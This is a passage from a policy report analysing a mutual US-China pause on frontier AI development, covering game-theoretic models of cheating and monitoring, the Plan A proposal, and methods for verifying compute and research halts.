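Epoch AI's estimates for individual models offer a rough check on Gan's assumption that compute doubles every six months. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train in 2023, and xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. That is a 24-fold increase in 28 months, or a doubling about every six months. But Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, and GPT-5, released a month later, took only about an eighth as much. The size of a single training run is also a poor measure of a country's total installed compute.

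An error in this growth rate would not change the result much for a unilateral pause, since halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months. The error would matter much more in a long mutual pause, when unused compute can accumulate for years.

### When a halt narrows the gap, and when it does not

If the leader pauses alone and the follower keeps working, the gap narrows. Chip controls and better security can delay the follower, but they cannot preserve the lead while the leader is paused. Stealing the leader's best model would let the follower close most of the gap at once.

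Racing does not protect against theft either. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies are far from secure against foreign governments, so China could obtain an advanced model soon after an American company built it. The group suggests that the United States might end up further ahead if it slowed development while improving security.

The arithmetic of the six-month example supports this for a slowdown, but not for a complete halt. A leader moving at half speed would keep the whole gap if it cut the rate of diffusion by about 63%, and a larger cut would widen the gap. Companies would find such a cut difficult, especially if they wanted to keep publishing research and selling access to their models.

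A mutual pause holds the gap steady if both sides stop research and the follower also stops adopting the leader's methods. If the follower kept copying freely, it would close 10.6% of the remaining gap each month at the diffusion rate in Gan's full model, leaving about 28% after a year. Bethe's panel had the same worry about leaks and espionage in 1958. A leader negotiating a mutual pause therefore has reason to ask for limits on copying as well as on training.

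Chip controls that stayed in force during a mutual pause would not change the capability gap while both sides complied. But if the controls let American compute grow faster than Chinese compute, the United States could pull away once the pause ended. The controls would also make the pause less attractive to China, which might demand their removal as a condition of pausing.

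## How long does a checked pause stay worth keeping?

A mutual pause can become harder to keep each month even if the capability gap stays the same, because both sides keep buying chips. A country that cheats in the third year has far more compute to use than it had in the first. Plan A, a detailed proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, includes a five-year pause. Gan's model can be used to estimate whether such a pause could last.

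### What Plan A asks of each side

Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario that its authors call "a recommendation, not a prediction." Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the premise: people cannot prevent the development of superintelligence, but they can slow it down until the world is ready. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030:

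- **2029:** The two countries agree not to race. They declare their compute and, according to *Executive summary*, an online digest of the plan, all new training stops while they negotiate.
- **Early 2030s:** Training resumes under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time. Developers publish their methods.
- **2035:** Both countries pause once AI has reached the level of top human experts, and set millions of these systems to work on safety research.
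- **2040:** Development restarts.

The United States gives up its lead in algorithms, since China can read everything American laboratories publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, called this "a serious concession to China" in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. In return, the deal guarantees the United States more compute than China, though by a much smaller margin than before. According to Forethought's critique of the plan, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the American share of the world's compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%.

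China gives up its chance of winning outright, accepts second place in compute and opens its data centers to American auditors. Each country also gives the other the power to destroy its new data centers. The United States might build them in Mongolia and China might build them in Canada, where the rival could reach them without attacking the owner's home territory. The chips in them might also need regular codes from the rival to keep running. The paper's term for this is "mutually assured compute destruction." If the deal broke down, both countries would lose the chips they had added since signing it.

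Kokotajlo thinks fear of losing control is the best reason for the leader to sign, but he offers two others for officials who don't share that fear. Superintelligence could let a president or a chief executive take over the United States from within, and countries that expected to be overpowered might start a war first. Even so, he thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal, because a country in front tends to think things are going well.

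*Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the plan, says China has reason to sign because it is losing and would benefit from an "enforced tie." *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, doubts that China sees itself as losing. China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else, and may not believe that being eight months behind in AI will ruin it. One of the plan's authors replied that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal.

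Roussel and colleagues found instead that the follower is harder to persuade. Much of the difference comes from the terms, since their pause keeps the follower behind, while Plan A lets it catch up. Plan A gets the follower's consent by having the leader give up its lead, which makes the plan harder for the leader to accept. Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5% to 20%.

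*Introducing Plan A* does not propose a much longer delay, on the expectation that any such deal would eventually fail. It points out that the main treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades and then lapsed. A small secret project could also reach superintelligence in somewhat more than a decade, and better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on modest computers. Yet if researchers have not solved alignment by 2040, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely. Countries would then rely on the agreement for longest in the case where its collapse would be most dangerous.

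### How much monitoring is enough

Gan models the decision the two governments face at a single review date during a pause. The game has five steps:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race.
2. If it accepts, each country pays for the monitoring in advance.
3. Each country then either keeps the pause or secretly advances, without knowing what the other has chosen.
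4. If only one cheats, inspectors may discover it before the response window closes.
5. If they do, the other country either restarts its own development or keeps waiting.

The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma at the beginning of this report, where survival is worth 1 and full control another 4.

| A country's choice | Its rival's choice | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
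| Advance | Pause | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Advance | Advance | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pause | Advance | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A country that cheats without getting caught in time receives 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time and its rival restarts, it receives only the 1.0 of an open race. Let q be the chance of timely discovery. Cheating does not pay if

3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q ≤ 2.5

which requires q to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Such a low chance is enough because a cheat stands to gain 0.7 and to lose 1.5. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The leader is relying on the follower's judgment that cheating is a bad bet, and a reckless or desperate government might take it.

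The inspectors' task depends on the length of the response window. If they make discoveries at an average rate of m per month, the chance of one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence therefore requires

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w ≈ 0.383/w

With a 12-month window, m must be about 0.032, which means inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a secret program.

The other limit comes from Gan's assumption that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m. A country that refuses the deal gets 1.0, so it will accept only if 2.5 − 27m is at least 1.0. This means m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months. With a shorter window, enough monitoring to deter cheating would make the deal worse for each country than refusing it.

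A cautious leader might want cheating to fail nine times out of ten. With a 12-month window, that would take six times as much monitoring as deterrence does and would cost 5.2, more than three times what either country gains from the deal. The most monitoring that both countries would pay for would catch cheating in time in only about 49% of cases.

Monitoring also doesn't remove the need for trust. If monitoring slightly exceeds the minimum, each country prefers to comply when the other complies but still prefers to race when the other cheats, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. With the minimum monitoring at the start of the pause, complying is worth 1.64 to the leader if the follower also complies and −0.13 if it doesn't. Since refusing the deal is worth 1.0, a leader that means to comply should sign only if it is at least 64% confident that the follower will comply too.

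### Why time runs out while the gap stands still

In Gan's main example, the follower's catch-up time is 12 months when the pause begins. Neither side gains any capability while both comply. But compute doubles every six months, so after two years the follower has 16 times as much compute. Because of diminishing returns, its own research would then run only four times as fast. Copying from the leader does not speed up in the same way, so the catch-up time falls only by about half, to 5.7 months.

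As the catch-up time shrinks, the response window shrinks too, so inspectors have to find a secret program sooner. The last column of the table repeats the calculation about the leader's confidence for each date.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Confidence the leader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | 64% |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 | 72% |
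| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | 83% |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | 98% |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | No deal |

The window reaches 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries would do better to race than to pay for enough monitoring. Well before then, the leader has to be nearly certain that the follower will comply. An agreement that was easy to justify at signing can therefore stop being worth keeping, even if nobody has cheated and the leader's lead hasn't changed.

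Changes in the terms or the circumstances can move the last worthwhile date a long way:

| Change to the main example | Last worthwhile date |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| Restarting takes one month | Month 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
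| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in an open race, not 50% | Month 10.8 |

Matched safety research makes the agreement more valuable. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, it cuts the chance of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the game raises the payoff from mutual compliance to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat, and both will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.4 months is enough.

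If monitoring costs half as much, the limit is month 31.8, but for a different reason. Gan's pause ends after 36 months, and a rival that began cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

The last row is a problem for the leader because improving its own prospects in an open race can shorten the agreement it is trying to protect. If the leader expects to do better than the follower in that race, the follower expects to do worse. The follower then gains less from a mutual pause, which preserves that unequal division, and more from cheating successfully.

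### Near equals have less time

A follower that relies less on copying catches up sooner, and stored compute helps it more. If copying supplies 61% of the follower's initial progress instead of 81%, the pause is worth keeping only until month 8, rather than month 18.9. At 41%, it is worth keeping only until month 2.5. If China has a tenth of America's compute, as Astral Codex Ten assumes, its own research would place it between the 61% and 41% cases.

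If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it would then take 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and neither country would sign.

Between rivals of equal capability, a secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once. What matters then is how large a lead has to be before it is decisive. Suppose it has to equal the progress a country would make in its first Δ months at full speed. If research capacity grows at a rate γ per month, the last worthwhile date is

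(1/γ) × ln[(e^(γΔ) − 1)/(e^(6.9γ) − 1)]

With Gan's growth rate, a 12-month lead gives month 12.4. If a six-month lead is decisive, the agreement is never worthwhile.

This case matters for Plan A because its rivals are supposed to be roughly level when the pause begins in 2035. Plan A also slows the growth of compute. Its figures for 2034 to 2040, as quoted by Forethought, amount to growth of about 26% to 100% a year, compared with 300% in Gan's model. With a 12-month decisive lead and Gan's other assumptions, the formula implies that the pause stays worth keeping for about 22 months at the fastest of Plan A's rates, 32 months in the middle of the range and 60 months at the slowest. Only the slowest rate would keep the agreement worthwhile for the full five years.

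That is probably too pessimistic about a hidden project, because Gan assumes that the cheating country uses its whole research program. Plan A expects auditors to watch at least 98.5% of each country's chips. In Gan's main example, a follower using only 1.5% of its compute would need about 24 months to catch up instead of 12, and longer if copying also took a lot of compute. Gan's timeline fits a country that diverts its declared data centers to forbidden work or openly throws the auditors out.

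### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. Nobody has measured what it would cost to discover secret AI research at a given rate, and doubling Gan's figure for that cost rules out the agreement from the first day. The trend is more reliable than any specific date. As long as compute grows and the other values stay fixed, a secret advance becomes quicker every month, and deterring it takes more monitoring.

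The game also treats it as decisive when the follower passes the frozen leader, which it might not be. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader notices nothing for 36 months. The follower passes the leader after 12 months, but then it has nobody to copy, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The follower gains from cheating only if it can use its temporary lead before then, for instance in a cyberattack or a war.

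A longer pause removes this protection. Under the same assumptions, the follower would finish by itself in about month 48, a year before a five-year pause ends. The leader might therefore lose the race by missing cheating that it could have tolerated in a three-year agreement.

Gan also simplifies punishment. Once the response window closes, the cheating country keeps its advantage, and the other country can neither stop the program nor penalize it. Even discovery within the window leads only to a race. A harsher penalty would reduce the monitoring needed. If a country caught in time received a payoff of 0 instead of 1.0, a 22% chance of discovery would deter it, and the agreement could survive with a window of about 4.4 months.

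### Would the leader really restart?

The prospect of being caught deters a country from cheating only if the other country would respond. In Gan's example, the other country would restart development, because restarting yields 1.0 and waiting yields 0.6. Restarting recovers a half share of control, but the country also pays for development and faces a greater risk of catastrophe.

The risks in that example are much milder than in the scenario Gan uses elsewhere, where a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that level, restarting is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8, or −0.2, to the leader, while waiting is worth at least 0, even if the cheat's program alone is as dangerous as the race. The leader would therefore rather let the follower win than race. A follower that knows this has no reason to fear being caught, so no amount of monitoring will deter it. With Gan's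 other values unchanged, the threat to restart is not credible whenever racing carries more than a 70% chance of catastrophe.

The people with the strongest reason to want a pause are therefore the least able to protect it by threatening to race. Safety research during the pause can make that threat credible again by making a race more survivable. In the scenario, the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, so the two countries would have to keep the pause going without it until then. The agreement is worthwhile until month 10.4.

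A less dangerous race doesn't necessarily make a checked pause last longer. If the race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the leader would restart from the first day, and the agreement prevents less harm and justifies less monitoring. The pause then lasts until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

Plan A adds the threat to destroy data centers. A government that believed a rival's secret program would probably kill everyone could carry out this threat even if it would not dare to race. But retaliation would destroy its own new data centers, which much of the economy would depend on by the 2030s. Forethought expects governments to hesitate, especially China's. If both sides lost their new compute, China's total would fall from about half of the United States' to a tenth, and an American cheater could already have copied its improved models elsewhere.

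Kokotajlo wants a country to lose a lot by destroying data centers, so that nobody does it over a tariff dispute. He concedes that if a country started building superintelligence and others thought it would probably be safe, they might be "too chicken" to act. Because the threat to destroy works best when governments are very frightened and the threat to restart works best when they are not, a leader with both is better protected than a leader with only one. But a moderately worried government might still do nothing.

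*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In the scenario, the two presidents bargain and threaten until one gives way. A country might also use the power to destroy data centers for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For instance, if China's economy came to depend less on chips than America's, destroying both sides' chips could benefit China. The author who replied to the critique welcomed better rules but thought that transparency and case-by-case bargaining would still be better than an uncontrolled race.

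### Terms that would give a leader more time

The most direct remedy is to limit the growth of compute. Forethought calculates that, with the growth Plan A allows, the world would have about 10,000 times as much compute in 2040 as in 2030. By the plan's estimate, each tenfold increase makes a runaway advance in AI about five times as fast. A breakthrough that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. An inspection followed by a decision between governments could not reliably keep up. Forethought proposes building no new chip factories or data centers at first and letting algorithms improve slowly.

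Kokotajlo considers that a reasonable alternative but prefers to add chips, because governments can destroy data centers but cannot make researchers forget an algorithm. He also thinks new kinds of AI are more dangerous than larger versions of familiar ones, and that safe methods may need ten times as much compute. Gan's model cannot settle whether to add chips, because in it extra compute speeds up a secret advance but does nothing for safety research unless a larger share goes to it. A leader that mainly fears a secret advance should ask for a tight limit on new chips. It can relax the limit later if its researchers show they need more, which is far easier than persuading both countries to dismantle data centers.

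The leader should also ask for review dates at which the standard for inspectors becomes stricter. A promise to find any secret program within a year may be good enough when the pause begins. But if the follower starts one in month 12, it catches up 8.6 months later, so inspectors who find it after ten months would meet the standard but be too late. Each review should recalculate the catch-up time from current chip stocks and produce new evidence of compliance. If both sides simply renew the agreement, a secret program can continue from one period into the next. If the required monitoring becomes too burdensome to justify the agreement, the two countries can end the pause on a planned date, before either is tempted to break it.

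Finally, the leader has to be able to restart quickly. Each month of preparation shortens the response window by a month, and in Gan's example the first two months shorten the time the agreement stays worth keeping by eight. The leader would need to keep a research team together, reserve data centers for it and decide in advance who can order a restart. Kennedy's delay before atmospheric nuclear testing resumed was almost eight months. With a delay that long, Gan's agreement would be worth signing only if the follower needed nearly 15 months to catch up, and the follower in the example needs 12.

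## Can each side check that the other has stopped?

In Gan's model, the agreement lasts only as long as inspectors can find a secret program within the response window, and the model assumes they can do so at a certain price. Real inspectors could do it only if breaking the halt required a country to build, buy or say something that outsiders would notice.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for the two leading countries and looks to past cooperation for lessons. The study was published by the Safe AI Forum, and its twelve authors include scholars from both countries. Shih, Song and colleagues argue that verification could let the two governments work together on more cross-border risks, because each would be more confident that the other was keeping its commitments.

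The study considers how governments can turn broad goals into specific, testable claims. It then discusses three approaches, which rely on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Roughly, an inspector's visit is oversight, a sealed record of a computation is proof, and a chip that blocks forbidden work is infrastructure. Shih and colleagues caution that some of the methods are more mature than others. They call for more testing, discussions with governments and companies, and research on verification that both countries can trust.

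### What would give a cheater away

A promise to stop developing more capable AI covers several activities, some much easier to observe than others. This table ranks them from most to least visible.

| What the halt covers | What could reveal a breach | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centers | Construction, cooling equipment, power use | High, even from space |
| Chip stocks | Factory and sales records, counts on site | High for new chips, lower for chips already sold |
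| Large training runs | Records from inside the data center | Low from outside, potentially high from inside |
| Improvements made after training | The same records | Low, because the work is smaller and resembles ordinary use |
| Research that needs little compute | People, documents, unexplained gains in models | Very low |

Companies train models and serve customers on the same kinds of chips, often in the same buildings, so satellite images can't show which of the two a data center is doing. Improvements made after the main training run are harder to spot because they usually need less compute. Reinforcement learning also resembles serving customers, because the model spends much of its time producing answers.

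AI research can be very hard to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with less compute than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Most consumers own less compute than that, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

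### Finding the buildings

Data centers produce a lot of heat, and satellites can spot the equipment that removes it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site can be and still be detected this way. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW). It fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers normally found on much larger buildings. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones.

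At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. At 100, the whole site fits in a 12-meter container.

Electricity records offer another clue, because a data center draws nearly the same power day and night. However, cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too, and inspectors would need the power company's help. Looking for smaller data centers also means ruling out more innocent sites, just as looking for smaller nuclear tests meant ruling out more earthquakes. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

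The next table shows how long a hidden site would need for training runs of three sizes: the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, and xAI's Grok 4 from 2025. It assumes each H100 runs at about 40% of its top speed.

| Size of site | Can satellites find it if nobody disguises it? | Treaty limit (10²⁴ operations) | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | No | 10 months | 17 years | 400 years |
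| 1,000 H100s | Unlikely | 4 weeks | 20 months | 40 years |
| 10,000 H100s | Usually | 3 days | 2 months | 4 years |
| 100,000 H100s | Yes | 7 hours | 6 days | 5 months |

A country could therefore exceed the treaty's limit in a building that nobody would notice. Some other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, which would be much easier to police but would allow training runs twice as large as Grok 4's. Verification will get harder as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

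Deliberate concealment makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although the larger one would be difficult to hide. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding such sites than public research suggests.

Nuclear inspectors already depend on such agencies to find secret sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how national agencies pass tips to international inspectors, who then investigate. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though according to Scher, none ever has.

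### Counting the chips

New chips are easier to track than existing ones because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data center. China would also have to admit inspectors to its own chip factories.

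If this worked, a hidden stockpile could not grow after the agreement began. That would remove much of the danger that growing chip stocks create in Gan's model. A country could still divert chips from its declared data centers, but inspectors would be watching them.

Chips that companies have already bought are harder to account for. Researchers could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in an Epoch AI estimate to the companies that owned them. But the individual data centers that Epoch AI has identified hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search.

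Plan A depends heavily on this kind of accounting. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan, each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check the results. About 99% of AI compute sits in large data centers that governments could declare. The checking equipment would initially cost less than $10 billion and might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

Rodriguez and Cox also report that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That would be reassuring only while the open projects were advancing, and they would be stopped during the pause planned for 2035.

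The chips that auditors missed could also matter. Plan A's auditors might not be watching 1.5% of chips, which would be about 17,000 of the roughly 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to China. A government might be able to hide that many. On the earlier estimate, a follower using 1.5% of its compute could catch up well within a five-year pause.

### Seeing what the computers are doing

Inspectors could start visiting declared data centers as soon as governments let them in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that they count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that, without special tools, an inspector standing beside a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations.

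One such tool is a sealed record. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a version that works roughly like this:

1. Devices attached to the data center's network record the information that passes through it.
2. Inspectors receive a short code calculated from each record. The code does not reveal the record, but it would no longer match if anyone altered the record.
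3. The data center's owner keeps the records. Later, inspectors choose some codes at random, and the owner has to produce the records behind them.
4. A secure computer confirms that the records match the codes, repeats some of the work, and reports only the facts that both sides agreed to disclose.

Random checks can catch forbidden work even if inspectors examine only a few records. If 1% of the records came from forbidden work, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The checks work only if the devices record everything. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a design for recording all the traffic between a data center and the outside world, but it does not cover undeclared sites.

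*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data center computing if an agreement took effect today, but could after five years of serious effort. This estimate is based on pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to split a training run among many small data centers with little loss of efficiency.

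Engineers might design and build the verification system's devices for network cables within several months, but using them at scale would require more research. New security features inside AI chips would take several years, because companies would have to design and make the chips, then replace much of the existing stock. The two sides would also need to build and guard a neutral data center together, where they could check secret records.

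Recent Nvidia chips already support confidential computing, which lets people run an agreed calculation on private data and see only the result. An article in Lawfare argues that this is probably enough to begin verification. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools, has tried such an approach with Anthropic and Britain's AISI. But unlike a company that volunteers for a test, a government running a secret program would have a strong reason to attack the system.

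Harack and colleagues are more specific about timing than Shih and colleagues, but both groups think much work remains. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, still recommends that Washington use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. That recommendation suggests that most of the five years' work lies ahead.

### Chips with built-in guarantees

Another approach is to build the checks into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes adding a small security processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could prove what the chip had done or block it from breaking agreed rules. An agreement could then allow ordinary use of the chip but block its use in forbidden training runs.

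The main difficulty is convincing both countries that the processor has no hidden flaws. Commercial designs are usually not secure enough, because manufacturers hurry to release new chips and expect attackers less determined than a rival country. A rival might also suspect that the processor was weakened deliberately, as some people have suspected of two American encryption standards.

The two sides could design a new processor together and justify each choice. They could also install two processors, one made by each side, and have the chip lock itself if their answers differed. Production would need close supervision too. If inspectors examined one in every thousand finished devices, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, and a 95% chance if there were 3,000.

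Even if the new chips worked perfectly, millions of older ones would still lack the processor. Governments would have to register those older chips and keep them out of secret data centers, and intelligence agencies would still need to search for violations. Built-in guarantees could make a long agreement cheaper and less intrusive to monitor, but they cannot support a pause that has to begin next year.

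### Finding forbidden research through people

When research leaves few physical traces, inspectors have to rely more on the people who do it. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people could contribute to leading AI research, which is few enough for a government to monitor many of them. The paper lists 28 possible measures and rates whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering as probably the most effective against secret projects.

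Whistleblowers need a safe way to report and a reason to take the risk. American financial regulators pay them 10% to 30% of the penalties they help collect, and have paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Both countries could start such programs and interview researchers without new technology. But employees would probably find it much harder to expose a secret program in China than in the United States, so these measures might reassure the American government less than the Chinese government.

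Scher favors automated code reviews at organizations that admit inspectors. These reviews could flag forbidden research without showing company secrets to a human inspector. Inspectors could also review the methods used in any training on monitored chips. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so secret researchers would eventually want a lot of compute to test their ideas. If they tried to use a declared data center, inspectors could spot the new method and catch them.

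Testing a country's models for unexplained improvement might also help. But researchers cannot predict precisely how much better a model should get, and a government could keep its best model secret.

The case for relying on people will weaken as AI takes over more research. Most AI research has needed both human experts and compute, but Scher expects compute alone may soon be enough. A secret project would then have fewer employees who might talk, and a hidden data center could run AI researchers as well as their experiments.

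### What inspection gives away

The main theoretical objection to verification comes from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They argue that a country that reveals enough to prove it is complying may also reveal enough to give its rival a military advantage. Sometimes no level of openness is both convincing and safe. Two countries may then reject an agreement that both would want if they could trust each other.

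The leader mostly fears that inspections will reveal its methods. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) acknowledges that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American secrets eventually, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter. In the earlier example of a follower six months behind, a leak that closed a quarter of the gap would cut the catch-up time from 12 months to about 10, and one that closed half would cut it to about 8. A leak through inspections would therefore leave inspectors less time to find a secret program.

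The follower has fewer methods to protect, but like Khrushchev it may want to hide its weakness. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials expected safety talks to give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing could see this as a reason to limit the talks.

Inspections could also reveal targets. An inventory of every chip would help a rival plan the kind of attack on data centers that Katzke and Futerman fear. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would have fewer data centers to spare, so the same disclosure would be more dangerous to it.

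The leader needs inspections that don't reveal how its models work, while the follower also needs some protection for the location and purpose of its most sensitive sites. Sealed records would help the leader a great deal, but they would not hide where the follower's sites are.

Satellites can already find the largest data centers, which reduces the problem of targets. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors would see less of it. They also propose research on data centers in containers, which a country could move to undisclosed places while monitoring continued. Researchers have not yet shown that this would satisfy both an inspector and a military.

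A stricter halt can require less openness. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors can verify that a data center is switched off without learning what it used to compute. But a complete shutdown would cut off customers and safety researchers, whose work a pause is supposed to allow. Both sides would have to decide how much ordinary AI use to give up to protect their secrets.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and largely separate from the economy, and that verification has historically worked under those conditions. Those conditions might hold for a government project with its own data centers, but they do not hold for today's leading companies, which use much of the same hardware and staff to develop new models and improve commercial ones.

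### How good the checks have to be

Several weak methods could together provide the 32% chance of timely discovery that deters cheating in Gan's main example. Four methods that each had a 10% chance of finding a secret program in time would together have a 34% chance, if they failed independently. A leader that wanted a 90% chance would need 22 such methods. But the methods would probably fail together, because a government that hid a building from satellites would also conceal its power use and choose its staff carefully.

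In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that a pact can work without trust. She proposes that the two countries agree on early warning signs instead of a permanent speed limit. These signs could include AI doing much more AI research by itself or a sharp increase in compute use. When they appeared, both countries would slow or stop specified work before AI became dangerous. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but she wants cheating to be detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that each country prefers to comply.

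In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, Muhammad Amir doubts that either side could confirm that the other had stopped. He argues that inspectors cannot check an AI model the way they check a reactor, and that its ingredients are spread across the world economy. He prefers measures that help a country even if its rival ignores them, such as human control of lethal force and direct communication in a crisis.

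Amir is right that knowledge and small experiments are hard to control, but large data centers are hard to hide, so Wagman's standard is realistic for some kinds of halt. Some of her warning signs are also easier to check than others. Outsiders can estimate a country's compute much more easily than they can measure how much research its AI does, and a country that did not want to stop could underreport that research.

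Trust would still matter. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even Plan A's "trustless" system requires each side to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. Good verification lets each country rely less on its rival's word, but both must still accept the evidence. A pact could not work if the leader dismissed every reassuring report or the follower regarded every inspector as a spy.

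Neither government has an organization ready to run a verification system. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that expertise in advanced models and the authority to act on it usually belong to different officials. The main American testing center, for example, relies on voluntary agreements and cannot block a release. The Asia Society expects the two countries to spend at least one or two years building limited arrangements, beginning with shared risks such as cyberattacks. The incident hotline agreed in September is an early example.

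### Which halts are checkable today

A freeze on building very large data centers is the easiest halt to check. Each country can already monitor the other by satellite without its permission. But satellites would miss smaller sites, and the freeze would not stop either side from using the chips it already had.

With access to each other's territory, the two countries could also quickly verify that declared data centers were switched off, or that the chips inside them had not moved. A ban on making new AI chips is feasible if inspectors can enter the few factories able to make them. These measures would make a large secret advance harder, but a complete shutdown would be very expensive.

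Today, neither side can reliably check that the other has stopped large training runs while its companies keep serving customers. That could change within about five years if governments build the necessary equipment, and sooner for a small number of cooperative sites. The same equipment could detect many improvements made after training, but the smallest would be easy to miss.

No current method could confirm that a country had stopped all AI research or had no secret data center of moderate size. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might discover a violation, but a lack of reports would not prove that there was none. If a few thousand hidden chips were enough to build superintelligence, even excellent inspections of every declared data center would not make a halt safe.
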